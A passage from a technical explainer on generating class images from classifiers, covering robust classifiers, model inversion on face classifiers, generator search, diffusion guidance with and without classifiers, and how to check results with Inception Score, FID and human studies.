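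On the images aimed at it, each of the four classifiers matched between 48.6 and 51.3 per cent of people's choices. The average had to be 50 per cent, because the two classifiers in a pair always disagree and exactly one of them matches each human choice. The figures therefore don't show that robust classifiers do no better than chance. Only the split within a pair could vary, and the most uneven pair split 57.9 to 42.1. When Reznik and colleagues simulated a classifier that shared people's judgement, it matched 85.5 to 87.9 per cent of choices, and its partners matched the rest. The result is evidence that none of the four is much more human-like than the others, but it doesn't measure how far robust classifiers in general are from people.

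The figures for 17 other robust classifiers are more informative, because the search had not targeted them and so did not determine their average. These classifiers agreed with individual people 67.3 per cent of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3 per cent of the time. The best of the 17 reached 73.2 per cent. Those that withstood attacks better did not agree with people noticeably more often.

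These images are unusual by design, so the gap would probably be smaller on everyday photographs. The study also included no ordinary classifiers, so it doesn't show whether robust training brings a network closer to people. Earlier work by Golan and colleagues (2020) suggests that it does. On digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, when an image was made so that an ordinary and a robust classifier would disagree about it, people tended to agree with the robust one. But when the same team searched directly over pixels for images that two robust classifiers would label differently, the results were often unrecognisable, so robust classifiers have fooling images too.

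Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training controls a classifier's output only within a small distance of real photographs, which was four brightness levels per pixel value for the classifiers they tested. Beyond that distance, the training does not directly determine where one class ends and another begins, and most of any search that starts from noise takes place there. Keeping the search among natural-looking images does not solve this. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies that found adversarial examples on the data manifold itself, so a gradient can lie along the manifold and still lead to a natural-looking picture of the wrong thing.

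Reznik and colleagues suggest training classifiers to model both the images and the labels, as JEM and DAT do. In the 2020 experiments, such classifiers predicted people's choices better than purely discriminative ones. This is untested on ImageNet.

### When the target class is a person

If each class is a person, a recognisable picture of the target class shows what that person looks like. A model inversion attack exploits this in a face classifier trained on private photographs. The attacker picks a person from the classifier's list and searches for a face that gets a high score for that person. Current attacks search the inputs of a face generator, which keeps the face realistic, and use the classifier's gradient to steer the search towards the chosen person's face.

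In October 2026 Smith and colleagues tested whether the available defences still work when the attacker adapts. They changed only the score that the attack maximises and the step size, which they made ten times larger. They measured leakage as the share of reconstructed faces that a separate classifier assigned to the right person. Leakage rose from 82.3 to 96.9 per cent for an undefended network trained on FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity photographs, and from 10.5 to 69.2 per cent for a network with a defence called NegLS. NegLS had mostly made the search harder and left the information about faces in the network.

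Leakage also tended to rise with robustness. Smith and colleagues used undefended networks and three kinds of defence to fit a formula that predicts leakage from a network's accuracy with and without attack. The formula also predicted the leakage of other defences and training methods fairly well, with a pseudo-R² of 0.740, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The team also attacked a network that its makers had trained to be less robust. It leaked only 5.8 per cent on FaceScrub, even with the adapted attacks, and still identified 94.1 per cent of ordinary test photographs correctly.

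Robust networks may leak more because their gradients line up better with the changes a face generator can make. The gradients of adversarially trained face classifiers visibly trace the eyes, nose and mouth, and a 2025 study by Peng and colleagues found that networks leak more when this alignment is stronger. Smith and colleagues found the same tendency, but it was weak, with a pseudo-R² of only 0.085 for their alignment score on networks not used in the fit. They argue that the score depends on the path a particular attack takes, while robustness does not. The evidence that robust networks leak more is therefore stronger than the evidence that their gradients are the cause.

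Even the comparison between adversarially trained and undefended networks depends on the evaluator. With the original attack on FaceScrub, an ordinary evaluator recognised 67.6 per cent of the faces from an adversarially trained network and 82.3 per cent of those from an undefended one. An adversarially trained evaluator recognised 93.4 per cent of the same faces from the adversarially trained network and 46.3 per cent of those from the undefended one. Each evaluator did better on faces from the network trained the way it was, and Smith and colleagues treat neither evaluator as ground truth. Asking people to match the reconstructions to photographs of the targets would be a more direct test. Smith and colleagues also leave open whether any practical defence can reduce leakage without making the classifier less robust.

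## Adding a generative model, from generator search to diffusion guidance

Robust training builds some knowledge of what images look like into the classifier itself. The alternative is to get that knowledge from a separate generative model and let the classifier supply only the class. Bayes' rule shows how to combine the two. Taking logarithms turns it into a sum:

log p(x|y) = log p(x) + log p(y|x) − log p(y).

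The last term doesn't depend on the image, so its gradient with respect to the pixels is zero. That leaves

∇ log p(x|y) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(y|x).

The classifier supplies only ∇ log p(y|x), so ∇ log p(x) has to come from somewhere else.

Suppose an image is a single number x, and real photographs follow a bell curve p(x) centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier's confidence in the target class is 1/(1 + e^(−2x)). The gradient of its logarithm is positive everywhere, so a search that uses only the classifier keeps raising x. At x = 5 the confidence is 99.995 per cent, but fewer than one photograph in a million has an x that high. The gradient of log p(x) is −x, which pulls the image back towards 0, and the two gradients cancel at x = 0.52. The confidence there is only 74 per cent, because the most probable image of a class is not the one the classifier labels most confidently.

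### Searching a generator's code

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, took their model of images from a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers, its code, into a picture. A search over pixels can reach any image, but a search over codes can reach only pictures that the generator is able to draw. Each step goes as follows:

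1. The generator turns the current code into a picture.
2. The classifier scores the picture for the target class.
3. Backpropagation carries the gradient back through the classifier to the pixels, and on through the generator to the code.
4. The program moves the code a small step in that direction and leaves the weights of both networks alone.

The score was the target's logit minus a small penalty on large codes. The code was a list of 4,096 activations from a late layer of CaffeNet, because Dosovitskiy and Brox had trained the generator to reconstruct photographs from those activations. They trained it to produce pictures that matched the original photograph, caused similar activations in CaffeNet, and were classified as real by a discriminator. This training did not provide an estimate of how probable a given code was, so Nguyen and colleagues kept every number in the code between zero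 and a limit based on real photographs. This crude restriction substantially improved the pictures.

The choice of layer had a large effect on repetition, which hand-made constraints had done little to prevent. Codes from earlier layers again produced repeated fragments. Each number in such a code affects only a small part of the picture, so no number determines how many robins appear. Numbers from the later layer describe the whole picture, and those codes produced whole objects.

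The resulting pictures looked almost real. The generator had learned only from ImageNet, but it drew recognisable scenes when the researchers swapped in a classifier trained on Places, a dataset of scenes. Since the generator had not changed, the new subjects must have come from the classifier. The pictures were worse when the classifier was GoogLeNet or ResNet-50, possibly because these networks are built differently from CaffeNet, which the codes came from, or because gradients pass less well through deeper networks.

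Nguyen and colleagues still found no correlation between how strongly a picture activated its target and how recognisable it was, and they picked their settings by looking at the results. The pictures also lacked variety. For "cardoon", a relative of the artichoke, nearly every search ended in a close-up of the plant against a green background, much like the photographs that activate the cardoon output most.

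### Plug and Play networks

Nguyen and colleagues' Plug & Play paper, from later the same year, set out to fix the lack of variety. It writes one step of the search with three separate terms:

x ← x + ε₁ ∂log p(x)/∂x + ε₂ ∂log p(c|x)/∂x + noise of size ε₃.

The ε₁ term moves the image towards photographs in general, the ε₂ term moves it towards the target class c, and the noise keeps the search from settling on a single picture. With suitable small values, the images the search passes through are approximately random draws from p(x|c).

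Earlier methods correspond to particular settings. Setting (ε₁, ε₂, ε₃) = (0, 1, 0) leaves only the class term, and the search produces fooling images. Using an L2 penalty, which shrinks the pixel values at every step, amounts to assuming that photographs follow a bell curve around the average image, as in the one-number example.

To learn a better p(x), Nguyen and colleagues used a denoising autoencoder, a network that receives an image with added noise and tries to return the clean original. If R(x) is the network's output and σ is the standard deviation of the noise, then for small σ

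∂log p(x)/∂x ≈ (R(x) − x) / σ².

For example, if a pixel has the value 0.7, the denoiser returns 0.6 and σ is 0.1, the gradient for that pixel is −10. Removing noise makes an image more probable, so the denoiser changes the image in the direction the search should move.

This worked badly on pixels. The denoiser was a poor model of photographs, and the search moved slowly from one picture to another. The researchers then ran the search on the generator's codes and trained a second denoiser on codes. The search moved faster, but the pictures were no better or more varied than before. The pictures improved when the researchers made the generator part of the denoiser, which turned a code into a picture and then ran CaffeNet on the picture to recover a code. Forcing codes to pass through a realistic picture gave a better model of which codes are plausible. The best version made pictures of 227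 by 227 pixels for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and its cardoons varied more like those in real photographs.

The name refers to the ability to replace the classifier without retraining the generator. Nguyen and colleagues plugged in a network that writes captions, and the search then produced images to match a sentence.

VQGAN-CLIP, the popular version of this idea, combines CLIP with VQGAN, a generator that turns a grid of entries from a learned codebook into a picture. The user types a phrase, and the search adjusts the grid to bring the picture's CLIP embedding closer to the phrase's. Neither network needs further training for a new phrase.

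### How a diffusion model makes a picture

A diffusion model also learns by removing noise, but it does so at every noise level from faint grain to pure static. In training, the program takes a photograph x₀, picks a noise level t at random and mixes in random noise ε:

x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · ε,

where a_t falls from nearly 1 at the lowest noise level to nearly 0 at the highest. At a_t = 0.64, for instance, the result is 0.8 times the photograph plus 0.6 times the noise. The network sees x_t and t, predicts the noise, and adjusts its weights to reduce the squared error of the prediction.

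Generation starts from pure noise. At each step, the network predicts the noise in the current image, and the program removes part of that noise and usually adds a little fresh noise. Broad shapes appear first and fine detail last. Mathematically, the program draws each new image from a bell curve whose centre μ depends on the predicted noise and whose variance is Σ.

The predicted noise also contains the gradient that the classifier can't supply:

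∇ log p(x_t) = − (predicted noise) / √(1 − a_t).

The Plug & Play denoiser relied on the same fact, but it was accurate only for small amounts of noise. A diffusion model has learned the gradient at every noise level, including the pure noise where a search begins.

### Classifier guidance

In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) built on work by Sohl-Dickstein, Song and others to develop classifier guidance, which adds the classifier's gradient to each denoising step.

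Over one small step, the logarithm of the classifier's confidence is close to a straight line with some slope g. Multiplying a bell curve by the exponential of a straight line moves its centre by Σg and leaves its width unchanged. The guided step therefore draws the next image from a bell curve with the same variance Σ and the shifted centre

μ + s Σ ∇ log p(c|x_t),

where s is a scale that the user chooses. Take a pixel with μ = 0.30, a variance of 0.01 (so a standard deviation of 0.1) and a gradient of 1. With s = 1 the centre moves to 0.31, which is a small nudge compared with the random variation. With s = 10 it moves to 0.40, a full standard deviation.

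The classifier has to classify images that are still mostly noise. Dhariwal and Nichol therefore trained one on ImageNet photographs with the same mixture of noise used to train the diffusion model, and gave it the noise level as an extra input. Its architecture was the half of the diffusion network that shrinks the image, with a new output layer.

Multiplying the gradient by s is equivalent to raising the classifier's confidence to the power s. If two images are equally probable before guidance and have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, a scale of 1 makes the first 1.5 times as likely as the second, and a scale of 10 makes it about 58 times as likely. In the one-number example, the most likely image moves from x = 0.52 at s = 1 to 1.32 at s = 10 and 2.24 at s = 100. The classifier's confidence rises from 74 to 93 and then to 99 per cent, but only about one photograph in 80 has a value above 2.24.

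Dhariwal and Nichol first tried guiding an unconditional diffusion model, trained on photographs without labels. At a guidance scale of 1, the classifier assigned the target class a probability of around 50 per cent for the finished pictures, but they didn't look like that class. At a scale of 10, the probability rose to nearly 100 per cent, and the pictures for "Pembroke Welsh corgi" showed corgis. Unlike in the searches over bare pixels, pictures with higher scores looked more like the target class, because the diffusion model kept them realistic.

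### Variety for fidelity

They also guided a conditional diffusion model, which takes the class label as input and so estimates p(x|y) by itself. The table gives their results for ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels. Precision measures fidelity as the share of generated pictures that fall within the range of real ones in a classifier's feature space. Recall measures variety as the share of real pictures that fall within the range of generated ones.

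| Diffusion model | Scale s | FID | Inception Score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | no guidance | 26.21 | 39.70 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Unconditional | 1 | 33.03 | 32.92 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Unconditional | 10 | 12.00 | 95.41 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Conditional | no guidance | 10.94 | 100.98 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | 1 | 4.59 | 186.70 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Conditional | 10 | 9.11 | 283.92 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

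For the conditional model, each increase in guidance raised precision and lowered recall. FID penalises both poor pictures and missing variety, so it was best at the moderate scale. The Inception Score, which doesn't measure variety within a class, kept rising.

With perfect gradients, the second and fourth rows should match, because an unconditional model guided at a scale of 1 follows ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(y|x), the same gradient that an unguided conditional model follows. Their FIDs were 33.03 and 10.94, so the learned gradients fell well short of the ideal. The larger scale partly makes up for this, but the sampler would then no longer sample from p(x|y), even with perfect gradients.

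At its best setting, the guided model also beat BigGAN-deep, which had an FID of 6.95 and a recall of only 0.28. The guided model's pictures included single flamingos and a tench without a person holding it, while BigGAN-deep's included neither. But above a certain level of precision, BigGAN-deep kept more variety than the guided model.

### Why an ordinary classifier fails as a guide

Most images in a diffusion process are very noisy, and an ordinary classifier has not been trained on such images. Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, measured how soon this becomes a problem. They trained a small network, MobileNetV3, to label photographs of faces as female or not, once on clean photographs and once on noisy ones. Their diffusion model had 400 noise levels, and the accuracy of the classifier trained on clean photographs fell to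 chance before the 100th.

Its gradients were also unstable. They could change a great deal between two neighbouring noise levels of the same photograph, even though the two versions look almost identical. Guidance with this classifier pushed the images so far off course that the diffusion model could not correct them, and the process produced no pictures.

The usual repair is to show the classifier an estimate of the finished picture. Since the diffusion model predicts the noise, one can subtract all of it at once:

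estimate of x₀ = (x_t − √(1 − a_t) · predicted noise) / √a_t.

If a_t is 0.64, a pixel with a true value of 0.5 and a noise value of 1 becomes 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.0. A perfect noise prediction recovers (1.0 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5, and a noise prediction of 0.9 gives about 0.58. In Vaeth and colleagues' test, giving the classifier this denoised estimate restored most of its accuracy and made its gradients steadier, though less steady than the noise-trained classifier's. It also needs much more memory, because backpropagation passes through the diffusion model at every step.

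Vaeth and colleagues then averaged the gradients over time. At each step, the new average combined 99 per cent of the previous average with 1 per cent of the new gradient. Because the average started at zero, the unreliable gradients of the earliest steps had little effect. With both repairs, the ordinary classifier guided the model slightly better than the noise-trained one, judged by the FID between the generated faces and real photographs labelled female.

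In another test, the model generated pictures of three kinds of ball. Guidance towards "baseball" raised the share of pictures the classifier labelled as baseballs from 30 to 91 per cent, and the FID against real baseball pictures fell from 155.2 to 18.5. The same classifier both guided and labelled the pictures, so the FID is the better evidence. Both tests had only two or three classes, which are much easier to tell apart than ImageNet's many breeds of dog.

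Javid, Bagheri and González-Prelcic (2025) found in *Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization* that, on ImageNet, an ordinary classifier can also become confident too early. Even when it works on denoised estimates, it may give the target class a probability of nearly 100 per cent when the picture is only half-formed. The gradient of the log-probability is then close to zero, so guidance stops while most of the picture is still undecided. In the most confident quarter of the samples, confidence was near-perfect for most of the process. The researchers kept the gradient from vanishing by adding a term that pulls the classifier's output towards much flatter probabilities, with only about 10 per cent for the target. Their best FID at 128 by 128 pixels was 2.13, compared with Dhariwal and Nichol's 2.97 at that size.

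In *NatADiff*, Collins, French and colleagues (2025) report that guidance by an ordinary classifier typically produces a coherent picture that doesn't show the target class, although the classifier assigns it to that class. They attribute this to adversarial examples lying extremely close to natural images. The diffusion model keeps the picture near natural images while the classifier's gradient moves it to the nearest point with a high score for the target, and that point is often an adversarial example. A good p(x) therefore guarantees at most a realistic picture, and whether the picture shows the target class still depends on the classifier's gradient. Collins and colleagues weaken the adversarial part of the gradient by averaging the classifier's logits over transformed copies of the picture, much as *Feature Visualization* did for searches over pixels.

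### Guidance from an adversarially trained classifier

Training on noisy images doesn't guarantee good gradients either. Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, cite a proof that a classifier's gradients can be changed arbitrarily without affecting its accuracy or training loss, so ordinary training doesn't directly constrain them. They combined noise with adversarial training, adding a random level of noise to each photograph before searching for a small change that would make the classifier mislabel it. They stopped the search as soon as it succeeded, because a full-strength attack on an already noisy image would have overwhelmed the classifier early in training.

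The team used Dhariwal and Nichol's conditional diffusion model at 128 by 128 pixels and replaced only the classifier that guides it. FID improved from 2.97 to 2.85 and precision from 0.78 to 0.82, while recall fell from 0.59 to 0.56. Because these differences are small, the team also asked people to judge the images.

The survey used 200 pairs of pictures. Both pictures in a pair had the same class and starting noise, but each was made with a different guide. People chose the picture that was more realistic and closer to the label, or answered that they were the same. Of 5,018 answers, 40.4 per cent favoured the adversarially trained guide and 32.4 per cent the original. When each pair was decided by majority, leaving out answers of "same", the adversarially trained guide won 61.5 per cent of pairs and the original 31.5 per cent. Counting by pairs exaggerates the preference, because a narrow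 majority counts as much as a unanimous one. Both counts favour the adversarially trained guide, as does the FID, so its better FID is unlikely to have come only from exploiting the metric.

### Guidance without a classifier

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, had raised this suspicion about the original technique, noting that moving an image along a classifier's gradient resembles an adversarial attack on the classifier. Since FID and the Inception Score also rely on a classifier, guidance might improve these scores by fooling the classifier behind them, without making the pictures any better.

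They removed the classifier by rearranging the Bayes sum:

∇ log p(y|x) = ∇ log p(x|y) − ∇ log p(x).

A diffusion model that can predict noise both with and without the label can supply both terms on the right. To get one, Ho and Salimans trained a single network and hid the label from it at random, in 10 or 20 per cent of cases. To generate a picture, they ran the network twice at each step and combined the predictions:

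guided noise = (1 + w) · (prediction with label) − w · (prediction without label).

If the network predicts 0.4 for a pixel when given the label and 0.5 without it, then w = 3 gives 4 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.5 = 0.1. The label lowers the prediction by 0.1, and guidance lowers it by a further 0.3. Setting w to 0 leaves the conditional model unguided.

The method had the same trade-off as classifier guidance. At 128 by 128 pixels, the unguided model had an FID of 7.27 and an Inception Score of 82. With w = 0.3, the FID fell to its best value, 2.43, and the Inception Score rose to 158. With w = 4, the Inception Score rose to 421, but the FID was 21.53, far worse than without guidance.

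These results partly answer the suspicion by showing that guidance can raise both metrics without following any classifier's gradient. The difference between the learned predictions is generally not the gradient of any classifier, even a hidden one, because the predictions are not exact gradients. But the results don't rule out that the earlier gains came partly from fooling the metric, which is why Kawar and colleagues' survey is useful.

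The main reason to switch to classifier-free guidance was its simplicity. Classifier guidance needs a second network, trained on noise that matches the diffusion model's, whereas classifier-free guidance changes one line of the training code and one line of the sampling code. It also works with any input that the diffusion model can take, including a caption, so there is no need for a noise-trained version of CLIP. Image quality was a lesser reason. Running the network twice doubles the work, and when Ho and Salimans halved the number of steps to compensate, their best FID was 3.02, slightly worse than Dhariwal and Nichol's 2.97. In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe the method as critical to the success of diffusion models in practice.

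### When the guidance is too strong

Guidance without a classifier can still push a score too far. Ho and Salimans noticed that their strongly guided pictures had saturated colours, as pictures from searches over bare pixels often did. Song and Lai (2025), in *Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency*, report that high guidance scales often cause oversaturation and unrealistic artefacts, and test a remedy on several versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model.

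One explanation is that the formula extrapolates beyond the network's own predictions. In the example, the guided prediction of 0.1 lies outside the range between 0.4 and 0.5, the predictions with and without the label. *CACFG* (2026) cites Chung and colleagues for the argument that such extrapolation can push the image off the data manifold.

Pfrommer and colleagues derived a formula for the effect of guidance under simplified assumptions and checked its predictions on large image models. Guidance shifts the pictures in the same direction and gathers them around the picture the conditional model would make if it started from all zeros instead of random noise. Very strong guidance therefore tends to give variations on one picture, the same fault generator search had with its cardoons.

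The timing of guidance also matters. In *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026), a model generated an image from the prompt "a photo of four cups" with a constant guidance weight of 9. Early on, the strong guidance turned an ambiguous dark patch into the beginnings of a fifth cup, and later steps sharpened the cup instead of removing it. With weaker guidance at the start, the patch faded and the picture had four cups. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues, whose work *CACFG* also describes, go further and apply guidance only at intermediate noise levels. They found that guidance reduces variety at high noise levels and has little effect at low ones.

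Separate classifiers cause the same problem. With Vaeth and colleagues' noise-trained classifier, the faces became more like real photographs of the target class up to a guidance scale of about 40. Above that, the guidance overpowered the diffusion model and the faces became less like the photographs. *Enhanced Low-Density Region Exploration in Classifier-Guided Diffusion Models* (2026) describes another side effect, in which stronger guidance towards the centre of a class made the object larger and focused the picture on it. A picture with a bigger dog and less background may well get a higher score for "dog", but it leaves out much of what photographs of dogs contain.

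### Where separate classifiers are still used

A separate classifier is still necessary when the goal is to study the classifier itself. *DocVCE* (2025) applies diffusion guidance to classifiers that sort scanned documents. It makes counterfactual explanations, which are altered versions of a document that the classifier would label differently, to show what the original decision depended on. *NatADiff* uses a classifier's gradient to make natural-looking pictures that the classifier mislabels.

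Other researchers use a classifier to add a condition that the diffusion model never learned. Classifier-free guidance requires a model trained with the relevant labels, so adding a new kind of label requires retraining the model. Kawar and colleagues point out that a separate classifier lets users define new classes without changing the diffusion model, and guide an image toward two classes at once by adding their gradients. Vaeth and colleagues name protein and molecule design among the fields that use classifier guidance.

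*Enhanced Low-Density Region Exploration in Classifier-Guided Diffusion Models* uses a classifier to steer generated pictures away from the typical examples of a class and towards unusual ones. This alone lowered the pictures' fidelity, so the method adds a second term that pulls them back towards real data.

A classifier can also guide generation towards realistic images instead of a target class. In *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching*, Bojan, Sellam and colleagues (2026) did this with a flow model, a relative of diffusion models that turns noise into a picture along a smooth path. They ran the model backwards from real photographs and trained a classifier to distinguish the images along those paths from the intermediate images produced during generation. The classifier's gradient then moves a partly generated picture towards the paths that lead to photographs, so it corrects p(x)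 rather than supplying p(y|x). On CIFAR-10, this improved the FID from 4.34 to 3.47. The gradients became unstable without adversarial training, and a denoising network trained for the same job did slightly better, at 3.37.

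## Checking whether the result belongs to the class

A search that maximises a score will usually return an image with a high score, whether or not the image shows anything recognisable, so a high score isn't evidence that the search worked. The same applies to any other score that influenced the result. For example, someone who generates 50 images and keeps the one with the highest CLIP similarity can no longer use CLIP to judge it. The checks below are ordered by effort, from those that take seconds but miss a lot to those that need people.

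### A second classifier

The quickest check is to run the image through another classifier. Nguyen and colleagues did this with CPPN fooling images, evolving 1,000 on each of two ImageNet networks that differed only in their random starting weights, then testing each set on the other network. On average, 64.4 per cent got the same top label from the other network, compared with the 0.1 per cent expected from guessing among 1,000 labels. Most of these unrecognizable images would therefore pass a check based only on the label. Only 6.1 per cent passed the stricter test of getting the same label from both networks with more than 99 per cent confidence.

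Checking with a classifier of a different architecture catches more failures. AlexNet gave the same label to 20.7 per cent of the images evolved on GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet gave the same label to 17.3 per cent of those evolved on AlexNet. A rejection is therefore informative, but about a fifth of the images still passed.

Using several networks in the search itself did not prevent fooling either. Nguyen and colleagues evolved images to raise the average confidence of CaffeNet, AlexNet and GoogLeNet. After 4,000 generations, 231 of the 1,000 classes had an image with an average confidence of at least 90 per cent, so each network must have given it at least 70 per cent. CaffeNet is nearly a copy of AlexNet, and three more varied networks might have been harder to fool. But Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) used ten networks in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* They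 selected 20 fooling images that at least nine of the ten labelled alike, and asked people to choose between that label and three others that shared visible features with the image. People chose the networks' label less often than chance.

The check is weakest when the second classifier has the same training data and task as the first, as is usual in research on model inversion attacks. In *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) collected reconstructed faces that did not look like the person the attack had targeted. Second classifiers assigned between 74 and 98 per cent of them to that person, compared with less than 1 per cent of random photographs of other people. The comparison is a little unfair because a failed reconstruction may still share the target's hair or face shape, which a random photograph usually doesn't. Even so, Smith and colleagues relied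 on this kind of check, so the leakage figures they reported may be too high. Ho and colleagues propose using a multimodal language model for the check instead, because it was not trained to tell these particular people apart.

CLIP is a convenient second check on ImageNet classes for the same reason. *VITAL* reports CLIP results for pictures that the older method DeepInversion made from the network DenseNet121. DenseNet121 labelled all of these pictures correctly, and they had the best FID of the four methods compared, but CLIP recognised the target in only 10 per cent of them, against 58.7 per cent of VITAL's pictures and 70.6 per cent of real photographs. Neither good result was independent of DeepInversion's search, because the search used DenseNet121 itself and matched feature statistics, which FID also measures.

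### The Inception Score

The Inception Score needs a whole set of images. The Inception network, an ImageNet classifier, produces its label probabilities p(y|x) for each image, and p(y) is their average over the set. The score is

IS = exp( average over x of Σ_y p(y|x) log [ p(y|x) / p(y) ] ).

Suppose there are two classes and two images, with probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). The average is (0.5, 0.5), the sum is 0.37 for each image, and the score is 1.45. The score would be 2 if the network gave a probability of 1 to a different class for each image, and 1 if it gave both images the same probabilities. With 1,000 classes, the maximum score is 1,000.

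Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, nearly reached the score's maximum with noise. Their "generator" starts from random pixels and takes 100 small gradient steps to raise the Inception network's probability for class 1, then does the same for each remaining class in turn. The results look like static and score 986.10. Real ImageNet validation photographs scored 63 to 66 in the same paper, which computed the score in batches. The network's average uncertainty about such photographs, reported there as 1.97 bits, limits their score to about 255 however they are batched, so a higher score is a warning sign. Dhariwal and Nichol's most strongly guided pictures scored 283.92, though the comparison is rough because versions of the Inception network differ.

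Few people optimize the score directly, but Barratt and Sharma point out that using it to choose settings or decide when to stop training optimizes it indirectly. Such optimization also explains why samples from robust classifiers can score so well.

The Inception Score doesn't measure whether an image belongs to the requested class, because its formula doesn't include that class. If a generator drew a perfect school bus whenever someone asked for a goldfish, and a perfect goldfish whenever someone asked for a school bus, its score would not change.

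### What FID adds and what it misses

Unlike the Inception Score, FID also uses real photographs. It takes the values in a late layer of the Inception network, computes their means μ and covariances Σ for the real set (r) and the generated set (g), and combines them:

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½).

With a single feature, FID is the squared difference of the averages plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. Suppose the feature averages 3 in real photographs, with a standard deviation of 1. A set of identical images with the value 3 has an FID of 1, so the missing variety raises FID. But a set in which half the images have the value 2 and half have the value 4 has the same average and standard deviation as the real set, so its FID is zero, even though real photographs take all the values in between.

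FID is computed over a whole set of images, usually 50,000, so it can't be used to check whether a single picture shows a goldfish. Unless it is computed separately for each class, it is also unaffected by swapped labels, as is the Inception Score.

Even for sets of images, small differences in FID mean little. *The FID Lottery* (Dufour, Efros and Pérez, 2026) reports training the same image generator 25 times with different random seeds and drawing ten sets of samples from each copy. The FIDs ranged from 33.59 to 35.69. Retraining changed the FID 3.2 times as much as drawing new samples did, so the usual published error bars, which come from resampling one network, leave out most of the variation. Dufour and colleagues advise treating any gap below about 2 per cent as inconclusive. By that rule, the gap between the 3.29 of Yin and colleagues' classifier and the 3.30 of VAR-d16 is inconclusive,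 as is the gap between Ho and Salimans' 3.02 and Dhariwal and Nichol's 2.97. The rule comes from one family of generators, so it is only a rough guide for others.

Because the features come from an ImageNet classifier, the measure also depends on that classifier's categories. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) cites findings that FID depends on how well the mix of ImageNet classes in the generated set matches the real one, which can mislead when the pictures are faces. It also cites findings that FID underrates diffusion models' faces compared with human judgement. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) adds that stronger guidance can improve individual pictures while FID gets worse. This is partly because strong guidance also reduces variety, which FID is meant to penalize. Even so, a low FID doesn't guarantee that the individual pictures are good.

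FID can also be optimized directly. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) used it as a training loss and lowered the FID of a generator restricted to a single step from about 300 to 0.72. Training on the features of newer networks instead gave better-looking pictures with worse FIDs. *AdvFD* (2026) uses the term "Fréchet hacking" for cases where a generator is trained on a fixed set of features and the Fréchet distance improves much faster on those features than on held-out ones. Anyone who trains on FID or uses it to choose a model should also report the distance on another network's features.

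### Asking people

People can judge whether an image looks like a goldfish, but their answers depend heavily on the question they are asked. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed volunteers 48 of the CPPN fooling images, each with AlexNet's label for it and a label taken at random from the other 47 images. The volunteers picked AlexNet's label 74 per cent of the time, and 98 per cent of them picked it more often than chance. On their own, these figures suggest that the images were recognizable after all.

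A forced choice overstates how recognisable an image is, because people can reach the right answer by elimination. An orange-yellow blob looks more like a bagel than a pinwheel, so people choose "bagel", but they would also have chosen "pretzel" or "orange" over "pinwheel". Zhou and Firestone also ran a version with all 48 labels on the screen, and Dujmović and colleagues tested ten of the images with four labels each. The last column below applies a simple correction for guessing, giving the share of images people would have had to recognise to produce the observed agreement if they guessed at random on the rest.

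| Labels offered | Agreement with AlexNet (%) | Guessing (%) | Implied recognition (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's and one random label | 74.2 | 50 | 48 |
| All 48 labels | 10.1 | 2.1 | 8 |
| AlexNet's and three random labels | 49.8 | 25 | 33 |
| AlexNet's and three look-alikes | 28.5 | 25 | 5 |

If people had recognised the images, the values in the last column would barely depend on the labels offered. For the look-alike test, Dujmović and colleagues chose labels for objects that shared an obvious feature with the image. One image that AlexNet labels "volcano" contains a glowing orange curve, so the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp".

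The measured agreement between people and classifiers also depends on how it is counted. Zhou and Firestone reported that around 90 per cent of people agreed with the machine in the 48-label version, but they counted everyone who matched it on at least two of the 48 images, and half of those who matched it on one. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that 45 per cent of people guessing at random would be counted as agreeing. None of the 335 participants matched AlexNet on half the images.

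Zhou and Firestone concede that people probably couldn't have named the objects without seeing the labels. They reply that a classifier also has to pick from a list, and can't indicate whether an image merely resembles a bagel or looks as if it *is* one. That is a fair point about comparing people with machines, which was their subject. But someone judging a generated image needs to know whether it looks as if it is a bagel, and a forced choice doesn't measure that.

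One way to check whether an image belongs to the target class is free naming, in which the judge sees the image without a label and writes down what it shows. *VITAL* used both this and a simpler task, in which people saw the class name and rated how well the image fitted it, but notes that the name gives the answer away. Free naming is hard to score. *VITAL* used a language model to measure how close each description was to the class name, which adds another automatic measure. Deciding beforehand which answers count is slower but easier to check. Many ImageNet classes are also too specialised for most people, who would write "dog" for a good photograph of a Blenheim spaniel, so the test needs to include real photographs to show what score is attainable.

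An intermediate test is whether the image looks like any familiar object, even if it is the wrong one for the class. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) reports a rate of 71.2 per cent, based on people's judgements, for images made from AlexNet's class outputs.

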